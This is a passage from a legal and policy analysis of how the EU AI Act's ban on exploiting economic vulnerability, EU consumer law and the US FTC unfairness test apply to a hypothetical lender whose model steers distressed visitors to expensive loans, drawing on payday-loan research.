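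Most of the evidence comes from US payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%.

In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether borrowers understand how long they are likely to stay in debt. In early 2019, they asked 1,205 customers at 41 payday loan shops in Indiana how likely they were to take another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked the answers against lending records. According to the 2020 version of the paper, customers put the chance at 70% on average, and 74% of the control group borrowed again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, while the others were right on average. The researchers had also asked 103 experts to predict the result, and the experts expected an average error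 of 30 points.

Borrowers also seemed to want help to stop borrowing. The researchers offered some of them $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Someone who expects the reward to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50% would collect the $100 half the time, but going without a loan would sometimes be a sacrifice, so the offer would be worth about $40 to them. Someone who also wanted to restrain their own future borrowing would value it more. On average, borrowers valued the reward at 30% above this kind of benchmark.

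The researchers built these findings into an economic model. They estimated that, with a typical $500 loan limit, borrowers get 89% to 96% of the benefit that people with no self-control problems would get. Banning the loans therefore makes borrowers worse off in the model. Limiting how many times in a row they can borrow makes them better off in some versions of the model, because it leads them to repay sooner, as they would prefer in the long run.

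The model includes only two biases, poor self-control and mistaken predictions, and it describes a market that the state already regulates. The lender also charged every customer the maximum that Indiana law allowed, so nobody paid more for seeming desperate. An AI system could charge people more when they seem desperate. If inexperienced borrowers, whose predictions were off by 20 points, accept expensive loans more readily, a system that maximises acceptances will tend to find them.

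An earlier study, Melzer's *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011), found more harm. It compared households in Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which all prohibited payday loans, by whether they lived in counties within 25 miles of a state that allowed them. Among families with incomes of $15,000 to $50,000, access to the loans raised the share who had difficulty paying their mortgage, rent or utility bills by 5 percentage points, against an average of about 20%. People with access were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to put off medical care, dental care or buying prescription drugs.

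Melzer checked whether border areas had more problems regardless of payday loans. He found no significant effect on families too poor to qualify for the loans or rich enough not to need them. Border areas also had no more trouble with bills before the loans became available across the border. The result for health care is weaker, because people near the border may already have been postponing care more often.

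Melzer could not tell which families had borrowed, but assumes that one in ten did. On that assumption, the loans must have caused trouble with bills for roughly 60% of the borrowers who would otherwise have had none. That is a surprisingly large effect for loans of a few hundred dollars. Melzer suggests that part of it may be due to banks, which charge more for overdrafts where payday loans are available. *Competition in a Consumer Loan Market* (Melzer and Morgan, 2012) found that where states prohibit payday loans, banks and credit unions reduce overdraft fees but also lower overdraft limits and bounce more cheques.

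The Indiana and border results can both be right. A borrower may correctly foresee borrowing again, take the loan anyway, and later be unable to pay the rent. Melzer measured hardship rather than overall welfare, so the study doesn't prove that borrowers would have been better off without the loans. It is evidence against the lenders' argument that payday loans help people pay essential bills.

More recent studies examine state laws that cap interest at 36%. *Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses credit bureau records on nearly four million households to compare South Dakota, North Dakota and Illinois, which introduced caps, with seven states that had none. Among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, debt fell by about 15% to 17%, but the share who were behind on their debts did not fall. People with somewhat better scores got more credit.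 Since lenders often don't report payday loans to the main credit bureaus, the study may have missed some of the benefit of escaping those loans.

In Illinois, Bolen and colleagues found that the cap reduced the number of instalment loans to people with poor credit scores by 38% and increased loans to people with good scores by 16%. In a survey of people whose lenders had left the state, most said their loan had helped them. Respondents also described late bills, calls from debt collectors and utilities being cut off since the lenders left. Lenders' trade associations supplied both the loan data and the survey. The survey also can't show how the same people would have fared if they had kept borrowing.

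Supporters of caps describe the results differently. The Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!* reports that Illinois had 518 licensed payday loan shops in 2011 and now has none, while consumer lending has been "robust". This is compatible with Bolen and colleagues' data, in which the total number of instalment loans to people with a credit score rose from about 225,000 in the six months before the cap to 259,000 in the six months after, although the number to subprime borrowers fell from about 77,000 to 56,000. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group, also cites a 2012 study which found that after Georgia banned payday loans, banks there closed fewer accounts against customers' wishes, compared with counties in neighbouring states.

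This research moderately supports the least-bad-option objection to outright bans on expensive loans, because the riskiest borrowers do lose credit and don't clearly end up in less trouble. We can learn much less from it about a ban on exploitation, because none of these studies examined a rule that kept the loans available but stopped lenders from charging people more, or hiding a cheaper loan from them, because they were desperate.

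### Elements of a workable definition

A law aimed at that conduct would need to define selection, worse terms, gain and harm.

Selection means that the firm treats someone differently because of signs that they are less able to refuse. Without selection as a requirement, the law would cover any high price that a poor person happened to pay. The signs have to include proxies, or the hypothetical lender could escape the law by saying that it never asked about income.

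A regulator needs a baseline to decide whether terms are worse. Wertheimer's competitive market is hypothetical, so a more practical baseline is what the same firm offers people who cost as much to serve and carry the same risk, but have more alternatives. The firm's records could supply this. The comparison fails if a firm deals only with desperate people and overcharges them all equally. The regulator would then have to look at other firms' prices or costs.

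Gain means the extra profit the firm makes from the worse terms, after defaults and other costs. This definition excludes risk-based pricing and refusals to lend, though other laws may still forbid discriminatory refusals.

Harm is the hardest element to define, because it also depends on a baseline. If the baseline is having no loan, the lender can defend almost any price by showing that the alternative was eviction. If the baseline is the £52 loan, each borrower with the £80 loan has lost £28. That may be too little to count under a law that requires significant harm, as the EU AI Act does, unless the law adds up the losses of everyone affected, which come to £280,000 for 10,000 borrowers.

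## The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal protected only groups vulnerable because of age or disability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament widened it to cover social or economic situation, financial harm, and unintended distortion of people's behaviour. An amended draft that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes also covered "known or predicted personality traits or social or economic situation". The final text doesn't mention predictions. A lender could argue that lawmakers deliberately left them out, but the final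 wording doesn't depend on how a system detects that someone is poor.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of the ban. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The European Commission promised to review them regularly, but in June 2026 its download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), still offered only the original text and its translations.

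Under the Guidelines, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met: the marketing or use of an AI system, the exploitation of a listed vulnerability, material distortion, and significant harm. There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the distortion and the harm.

### An AI system on the market or in use

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The hypothetical lender's model fits the definition because it infers from a visitor's phone, postcode, browsing and time of visit which loan they are likely to accept. A fixed rule written by staff, such as "show the expensive loan after midnight", probably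 doesn't fit, since the software infers nothing. The ban could therefore apply to only one of two lenders that treat their customers identically.

The Act also applies to firms outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. It would therefore cover the lender if it were based in London and some of its visitors in Dublin used that output.

The European Commission interprets "use" to cover any moment in a system's life and any misuse of it. The lender would be responsible for how it used the model even if it had bought it from a software company whose contract forbade exploitation. Firms also have to keep monitoring their systems. The lender's system started showing the most expensive loan to people in distress only some months after launch, but that would not be a defence. The lender also couldn't avoid the ban by calling the first months an experiment, because the Act's exemption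 for research and development doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### A specific social or economic situation

Recital 29 of the Act gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission takes "specific" to mean that the person has a certain legal status or belongs to a vulnerable social or economic group. It expects most such situations to be fairly stable, but says that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also count. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely and the condition isn't specific in social or economic terms.

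This fairly clearly protects the person who lost a well-paid job last week. The low earner who budgets carefully is a harder case, because it's unclear how far the category extends beyond extreme poverty. The rich compulsive gambler has no relevant economic situation, but could qualify through disability, which the Guidelines define to include long-term mental impairments that hinder participation in society.

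The vulnerability must also be "due to" the situation. If a person with heavy debts buys an overpriced sofa because they love the colour, the debts didn't make them susceptible to the offer.

Some of the lender's night-time visitors had just been reading about rent arrears, and many of them may be over-indebted. Others may only need £50 until their salary arrives on Friday. Whether the ban covers this second group is open to argument, because a few days without cash can happen to almost anyone, like loneliness, but is an economic condition, unlike loneliness. The lender's use of proxies adds to the doubt, since the Guidelines treat low-income postcodes as a possible means of exploitation but generally do not treat a phone's brand and model as one.

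### What the Act means by exploitation

The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of such vulnerabilities in a manner that is harmful". Unlike most philosophical accounts of exploitation, this definition doesn't require an unfair gain or terms worse than a fair baseline. In one example from the Guidelines, a chatbot uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremism, and nobody profits.

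The definition includes something like selection. The Commission says that an app disabled people can't operate doesn't exploit them, because it doesn't target their vulnerability. The Commission is also more cautious about accidental bias that a firm doesn't know about.

The Guidelines' main example from finance is an algorithm that directs advertisements for "predatory financial products" at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. It exploits their susceptibility to the advertisements, which may come from despair, and causes them significant financial harm. The hypothetical lender also selects people by signs of distress. But the word "predatory" already implies that the product is harmful, which is the point the lender would dispute most. The Commission doesn't define the word, and a fast, expensive loan that prevents an eviction may not be predatory.

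### Material distortion

Distortion is material if it has a substantial effect on what someone does. The firm doesn't have to intend it, since the Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive here. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the system was likely to change it. The authority would normally consider the average member of the affected group, but it can consider particular people if the system tailors its influence to them individually.

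A fair way to apply this to the lender is to compare its site with a page that shows both loans and their total costs. Suppose 100 night-time visitors see only the expensive loan and 30 take it. If 28 of the 30 would still choose it after seeing both, the site has distorted very little. If only 12 would, the site has led 18 people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This comparison is fairer than one with a page that shows only the cheap loan, which would count all 30 decisions as changed. Every shop changes decisions in that sense by choosing what to put in its window, but the Commission wants an effect that undermines free choice.

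### How the ban on manipulation differs

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone, vulnerable or not. Like point (b), it requires significant harm. But under point (a), the technique must distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", a phrase that does not appear in point (b).

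The European Commission explains the difference by saying that vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions. That is true of small children but doubtful as a general claim about people who are short of money. The omission still helps them, because point (b) could protect a borrower who understands every cost but has no other lender to turn to. Point (a) and the proposed Article 5(3) of the consumer rules probably could not.

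The Guidelines partly undercut this reading. The Commission wants authorities to interpret shared concepts the same way under both points, and its discussion of point (a) describes material distortion itself as influence that appreciably impairs informed choice. If an authority applied that whole description to point (b), it would make no difference that point (b) omits the phrase about informed choice. The omission probably does matter, since lawmakers included the phrase in point (a) but not in point (b), and the Commission itself calls this a noteworthy difference.

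Hiding the cheap loan could satisfy even the stricter test. The Commission holds that people must know the available options to make an informed decision, and the night-time visitors don't know that the cheap loan exists. But an authority relying on point (a) would also have to show that the lender's choice of what to display was a manipulative or deceptive technique.

When both bans might apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the practice. Point (a) takes precedence if the technique works on people regardless of their vulnerability, and point (b) applies if the system targets a listed vulnerability. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, so someone who is lonely but financially secure is protected only by point (a).

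### When harm is significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and counts financial loss, financial exclusion and economic instability among its financial and economic forms. It suggests that authorities consider:

- how severe the harm is, including the way different harms combine
- the person's existing situation, and effects that build up over several actions
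- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed

A single £28 overcharge, as on the £80 loan in the earlier example, would probably not be significant, even for someone poor. Adding up all the borrowers' losses probably wouldn't be enough either, because the Commission says the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". A large total may, however, strengthen a case in which individuals suffer serious losses.

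A borrower who renews the loan five times, however, pays six fees, or £480, of which £168 is above the fair level. If the borrower needed that money for rent, the loss may also lead to arrears and anxiety. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals include harms that accumulate over time, so an authority should look at the whole chain of loans, not only the latest one.

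Point (b) covers harm to "that person or another person", and the Commission says authorities should consider effects on people who never dealt with the system. An example would be a child whose parent falls behind on child support because of loan fees.

The lender would reply that its loans do more good than harm. The Guidelines give this argument some support with their example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission says this chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is unavoidable and the long-term benefits outweigh it. The benefit of a loan that stops an eviction may also outweigh its cost. But any borrower who could have waited for the cheap loan could have avoided the extra cost, so the comparison only helps the lender with people who needed the money that night.

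The harm need not have happened yet, but it must be reasonably likely. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this requires assessing the concrete probability of harm, and that the Act leaves part of this work to providers and deployers, with criteria that are often abstract. The result can depend on whether an authority considers a single borrower or all of them. Suppose that 2% of people who take the expensive loan lose their home because of it. Any one borrower will probably keep their home, but among 10,000 borrowers about 200 will lose theirs, so the system is almost certain to seriously harm someone. Considering all borrowers suits a law about the safety of systems, but the Act doesn't state which approach to use.

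### Connecting the system to the harm

An authority has to show a plausible link from the exploitation to the distorted decision, and from that decision to the harm. The European Commission asks whether the firm could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. Harm from outside factors that the firm could neither foresee nor control doesn't count.

The lender can therefore argue that its loans did not cause the worst outcomes. A borrower who was already two months behind on the rent might have lost the flat without the loan, and studies of payday lending differ on how often such loans make things worse. But the lender can hardly claim that it could not foresee a borrower's financial trouble if months of its own repayment records show that night-time borrowers often fall behind.

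The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but it doesn't say in whose favour. If opacity helped the firm, a lender would have a reason to keep poor records of why its system chose each offer.

### Banking services that protect vulnerable customers

According to recital 29, ordinary and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful in themselves. The European Commission applies this to banking. An AI system for loans or mortgages may use a client's age or economic situation without exploiting a vulnerability if the system complies with EU law on financial services, consumer protection, data protection and non-discrimination, the firm designed it to protect and support vulnerable people, and it benefits them.

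These conditions make the exemption much narrower than one covering all lenders. A system that sets prices purely by the risk of default doesn't qualify because it isn't designed to protect anyone, although it may still be lawful because it doesn't exploit a vulnerability. The short-term lender's system doesn't qualify either, even though it uses no income or debt data, because the exemption depends on a system's purpose and this one is meant to sell loans.

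The Commission treats compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is lawful under the AI Act. Clear terms and valid consent would strengthen a lender's defence but not make it complete.

### The lender and its two variants

The table below applies the Act and the Guidelines to the lender's website, the sales chatbot that adapts its pitch, and the use of predictions to offer payment breaks. A court could reach different conclusions.

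| Element | Website | Sales chatbot | Payment break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Listed vulnerability | Unclear, as the group is mixed and the lender uses proxies | Passes if the customer mentions serious debts or a lost job | Probably passes |
| Exploitation | Probably passes if the site hides the cheap loan from people in distress | Probably passes if the pitch changes because of the distress | Fails if the break benefits customers |
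| Material distortion | Unclear without a comparison page | Probably passes | Probably fails if the costs are clear |
| Significant harm | Fails for one small overcharge, unclear for repeated loans | Unclear, for the same reason | Fails unless costs mount up |
| Causal link | Unclear | Plausible, with transcripts as evidence | No harm to link |

The chatbot is the easiest of the three to bring under the ban. A customer who types that they have lost their job and must pay the rent by Friday has stated their vulnerability. If the chatbot then stresses speed and delays mentioning the total cost, a transcript will show both the customer's message and the chatbot's response. The Court of Justice has held in consumer law that accurate information can still mislead if a firm presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. An authority might prefer point (a) if the chatbot delayed mentioning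 the cost to every customer, and point (b) if it did so only with those who sounded desperate.

If the lender built the chatbot on another company's general-purpose language model, that company would have duties too. The European Commission expects providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and it expects deployers not to bypass them.

The payment break is the kind of service the banking exemption describes, but the lender has to check that customers benefit. On a debt of £1,000 with interest at 3% a month, a three-month break adds about £93 to what the customer owes. That may be worthwhile for someone waiting to start a new job. But if the system learned to offer breaks mainly to customers who would never catch up, because those customers pay the most interest, the offer would need the same scrutiny as the expensive loan.

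On these facts, the website probably falls outside the ban if its customers borrow once and repay. The case against it is much stronger if records show a pattern of renewals and missed rent among people it steered away from the cheap loan.

### Narrow reading or precaution

Many of the unclear verdicts depend on how broadly an authority reads the ban, and the European Commission gives conflicting advice on this. In paragraph 57 of the Guidelines, it says authorities should interpret the scope of the Act's bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. In paragraph 115, it says the risk of harm to vulnerable groups calls for a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and potential for significant harm.

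An authority could reconcile the narrow and precautionary approaches by interpreting the Act's wording narrowly and taking a precautionary approach to doubts about the facts. It would then not extend "specific social or economic situation" to everyone who is short of cash before payday. But once it found that a system targeted over-indebted people, it wouldn't wait for proof that some had lost their homes.

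This works less well for the word "significant", because whether a £168 loss is significant depends on what the word means as well as on the facts. The Commission's examples don't settle the point, since the financial ones involve fraud, lost savings and growing debt, and it supports the precautionary approach mainly by referring to children. An authority that wanted to avoid losing in court would probably start with a case that satisfied the narrow reading.

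### Objections to the harm threshold

Scholars criticised the harm requirement from the start. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that it created loopholes, because harm can build up without any single event serious enough to count. It also objected that the draft ignored collective harm, and asked who would be responsible if one firm classified people and another used the classification to harm them. Cohen (2023) also argued that the draft was badly designed for dealing with manipulative AI.

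Lawmakers and the European Commission have since addressed some of these objections. The final Act covers financial harm and unintended effects, and the Commission also counts cumulative harm and harm to others. If a company sold a model that scored people's desperation and a lender used the scores to sell predatory loans, both could be liable, because providers must not market systems that are reasonably likely to be used in a prohibited way.

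It remains unclear what counts as "significant harm". *Significant Harm in EU Law*, which is about point (a), objects that an undefined threshold leaves too much to the discretion of whoever interprets it, and point (b) uses the same term. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds the threshold for both bans high and partly subjective. This may make a lender more cautious or more willing to take risks, depending on how likely it thinks enforcement is.

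Lawmakers added two bans to the AI Act in 2026 but did not change point (b). The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Neither requires proof of significant harm. That approach would be hard to apply to loans, because lawmakers can treat such images as harmful in every case, whereas the same expensive loan may ruin some borrowers but help others.

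The main defence of the significant-harm threshold is that other laws cover lesser harms. The AI Act leaves those laws in force, and the European Commission notes that consumer protection law does not require significant harm. A £28 overcharge that is too small for the AI Act could still result from an unfair commercial practice. This is a good defence for consumer sales, provided that consumer law protects people in financial distress. It is weaker for a company that sells exploitative software to lenders and never deals with borrowers, because the AI Act can stop the sale of the system before anyone has taken out a loan.

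## Unfair and abusive practices under consumer law

Consumer law applies whether a lender picks its offers with a trained model or a rule written by its staff, so the hypothetical lender would gain nothing by arguing that its software isn't an AI system. Most consumer laws also set a lower threshold for harm than the AI Act does. The difficulty is showing what the firm did wrong, and the tests for that differ considerably between the EU, the US and the UK.

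### The general clause in EU law

Article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour. The European Union's definition of professional diligence measures a trader's skill and care by "honest market practice and/or the general principle of good faith". If every short-term lender trained its software to maximise accepted loans, a lender could say that it followed market practice, but the "and/or" would still let an authority ask whether it acted in good faith. A loan officer who hid the cheaper loan from customers who looked desperate would struggle to pass that test, and a lender whose software did the same should probably fare no better.

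Material distortion is defined more narrowly here than in the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability. The practice must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the earlier example, only 12 of the 30 night-time visitors who took the expensive loan would still have chosen it after seeing both loans, so the other 18 made a less informed decision because of the page. An authority doesn't have to show that any of them fell into debt, or even that they lost much money. But the test gives little help to a borrower who knows every cost and has no other lender.

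When a trader directs a practice at a group, Article 5 uses the average member of that group as the benchmark, and it doesn't require a human to have picked the group. The lender's software shows one version of the page mainly to people who arrive at night after reading about rent arrears, so a judge could reasonably ask how a typical night-time visitor would react. The lender would want the judge to consider the average consumer instead, who might notice that only one loan is on offer and look elsewhere.

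A practice can also be unfair because it misleads. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Directive, a trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. For pages that offer a product for sale, the Directive lists information that always counts as material, including the product's main characteristics and total price. The list doesn't include the trader's other products, and shops have no general duty to mention a cheaper one. The case that a page misleads is much stronger if it describes the expensive loan as "our best offer for you", because Article 6 covers claims that deceive people about a price advantage, even if the facts are accurate and the overall presentation is what deceives.

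### Aggressive practices and undue influence

Article 8 forbids aggressive practices, in which harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Undue influence is the form most likely to apply to a lender. It occurs when a trader exploits a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

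Article 9 lists factors a court should take into account, including the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice. Another factor, in Article 9(c), is the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement and "of which the trader is aware".

The hypothetical website shows a visitor one loan and lets them leave, which is hard to describe as pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about phone contracts that customers had to sign while a courier waited, the Court of Justice held that undue influence involves actively forcing the consumer's will through some degree of pressure. The courier's presence alone was not enough, but the courier's conduct could be undue influence if, for example, it included a warning that any delay would mean worse terms. The website does nothing similar unless it adds a countdown or a warning that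 the offer will disappear.

It is also unclear whether the website has power over a first-time visitor. The lender has some advantage because it knows what works on people with similar records, and that would count as power under Helberger and colleagues' account of digital vulnerability. A court might want something more concrete, such as a debt that the customer already owes. If a customer is two weeks late with a payment, the lender can threaten charges or collection, and that threat puts pressure on the customer to accept an offer to roll the debt into a new loan.

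The sales chatbot is a much better candidate. Suppose a customer types that they have lost their job and will be evicted on Friday, and the chatbot replies three times that tonight's rate won't be available tomorrow. The messages are persistent, use time pressure, and respond to a misfortune the customer has just described. If the rate will be available tomorrow, an authority has an easier case, because the Directive's blacklist forbids falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. This ban applies however calm or well informed the customer is.

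### Compass Banca

In *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024, the Court of Justice considered insurance sold to people who needed a loan. The Italian bank Compass Banca offered customers a personal loan together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority found that many thought they had to take both. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, recount that the authority asked for a seven-day gap between signing the loan and insurance contracts, rejected the bank's alternative proposals, and in 2019 fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. In judging how serious the practice was, the authority stressed that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly.

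The bank appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the law should still treat the average consumer as a rational decision-maker, given research on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment and choice. The bias in this case was framing, in which the way a seller presents a choice affects what people choose.

The Court kept the average consumer as the standard but accepted that biases can impair this person's decisions. It added that a risk of bias isn't enough. An authority must show that the practice, in its particular circumstances, would materially distort the behaviour of someone reasonably well informed and observant. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

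The judges also held that offering a loan and insurance together is not always aggressive, because framing "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure", though it could still be misleading. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the case, highlights the circumstances the Court mentioned: a loan applicant is normally in need, the contracts were complex, the two offers came together and customers had little time. Need can therefore be considered even when the benchmark is the average consumer, without proof that borrowers belong to a vulnerable group.

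*Compass Banca* makes the lender's website less likely to be found aggressive and more likely to be found unfair in some other way. Showing only one loan resembles framing more than pressure, and the visitors are short of money and time. The need for firm evidence would usually favour the trader, but a firm that optimises its site has often collected that evidence itself. If the lender once tested a page showing both loans, and the share of night-time visitors choosing the expensive one fell from 30% to 12%, an authority could use the test to establish distortion.

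The ruling also limits when an authority may order a cooling-off period. It may do so only after finding a practice unfair, not as a general precaution, and only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with the trader's business. In the lender's case, a seven-day wait would make the loan useless to someone facing eviction in the morning. An order to show both loans with their total costs would burden the lender less and still let that borrower take the fast one.

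### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly without Member States having to turn it into national law. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission attributes inconsistent interpretations to the 27 national versions of the Directive, and says a regulation would also allow the EU to enforce some of the rules centrally. The proposal keeps the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and adds a chapter on digital markets. Breaching that chapter would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

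Article 10 of the proposal may matter most to the hypothetical lender. It would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A page that hides the cheap loan from some visitors could break this rule, and an authority would not need to show that those visitors were vulnerable.

Article 12 deals with advertising based on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. It would forbid such advertising when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses special categories of data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), these categories include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not income, debt or missed payments.

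The lender's advertisements would fall outside Article 12 because it profiles adults by their phone, postcode, time and browsing. They would still fall outside it if the lender bought a list of people in arrears and advertised to them openly. A betting company that profiled someone as a compulsive gambler would probably be using health data, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a special category belong to that category. Article 12 would then protect a compulsive gambler, even a rich one, from targeted advertising, but not a low earner or someone who has just lost a job.

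Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes the Commission's earlier concern as advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the proposal's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising of this kind, but Article 12 omits it. The explanatory memorandum still refers to a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes", and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, a web page summarising the package, lists unfair personalisation that targets vulnerabilities among the problems it would address. Article 13 mentions vulnerable consumers but covers only personalised pricing.

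Trade associations had argued against a wider ban. IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers, raised much the same privacy objection as CIPL. It added that companies could not lawfully process sensitive data about someone's health or finances without explicit consent, so the rule would amount to "a de facto ban on personalised advertising".

This argument is stronger for illness than for debt. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing any personal data, but its stricter rules for special categories don't cover a person's finances. A ban could also apply only to traders who already know that someone is in distress, which would give nobody a reason to collect more data. That would cover the list of people in arrears but not the hypothetical lender, which can truthfully say that it has never identified a customer as being in distress. A rule that covered this lender would have to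 be based on how its advertising affects different groups, and the lender would need some data to check that.

Other industry groups doubt that new rules are necessary. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, argued that existing law already addresses manipulative design, false urgency and misleading advertising, and that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards. Peters (2026), writing for CCIA in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, made a similar argument. Existing law does address false urgency. But the current Directive does not clearly prohibit a lender from showing an accurate, pressure-free advertisement for an expensive loan only to people who are behind on their rent.

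Consumer and digital rights groups wanted broader protection. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, asked lawmakers to update the definition of the average consumer, which the proposal leaves largely unchanged. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to selling, and that companies infer these weaknesses and adapt to them. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often already forbids deceptive design, but says that regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments and the practices spread anyway. That is a good argument for the proposal's blacklist of ten deceptive designs, and it would support an equally clear rule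 on advertising to people in distress.

National lawmakers could add such a rule for lenders. The current Directive generally stops Member States from adopting stricter rules, but Article 3(9) makes an exception for financial services, which the proposal would keep. A country could therefore forbid credit advertising that targets people in arrears, but it would have much less freedom to forbid the same targeting by a company that sells furniture or mobile games.

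### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, also protects borrowers. Member States had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers loans below €200, which its predecessor excluded, and so extends to many short-term lenders.

Article 13 requires lenders to tell consumers clearly when an offer is personalised through automated processing of personal data. The hypothetical lender's page would need such a notice, because the model uses the visitor's record to select the loan. The notice might prompt some visitors to ask what other people see. But the article doesn't require the lender to show the other loan or explain why it chose this one, and a person who needs money before morning may not stop to investigate.

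Article 18 would change the lender's business more. Before granting a loan, the lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender that never asks about borrowers' finances can't meet this requirement. The lender may not use special categories of data or information from social networks, and it may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed.

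The lender could still use its model to choose which loan to show, and ask about income only after the visitor clicked "apply". The assessment would stop some loans to people who couldn't repay them. It would not stop an overcharge, because a borrower who could just afford an £80 fee would pass, as would one who was charged £52. But it would give the lender records of its customers' income and spending. The lender or an authority could compare those records with the loans the model had offered to see whether people in financial distress were getting the expensive one, so after a few months the lender could hardly claim that it had no way of finding out.

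Article 8 also requires Member States to ban advertising which suggests that credit would improve a person's financial situation, and allows them to ban advertising that stresses how quickly or easily people can get it. A page headed "cash in ten minutes" may therefore be lawful in one country and not in another. Article 17 forbids lenders from granting credit unless the consumer has first requested it and explicitly agreed to it. The US card issuers that Bord and colleagues studied start most credit limit increases themselves, and would have to change that practice in the EU. Article 26 lets borrowers withdraw from a loan within 14 days if they repay it with the interest to date, so they can switch to the cheap loan if they hear of it in time.

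### The US unfairness test

In the US, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair practices in commerce. Since 1994 the statute, at 15 USC 45(n), has allowed the FTC to declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

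The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main ground for its decision. It doesn't have to show that the consumers were vulnerable or that the firm intended harm.

Under a 1980 FTC policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury. The lender's £28 overcharges could therefore count when added together, but probably not under the AI Act.

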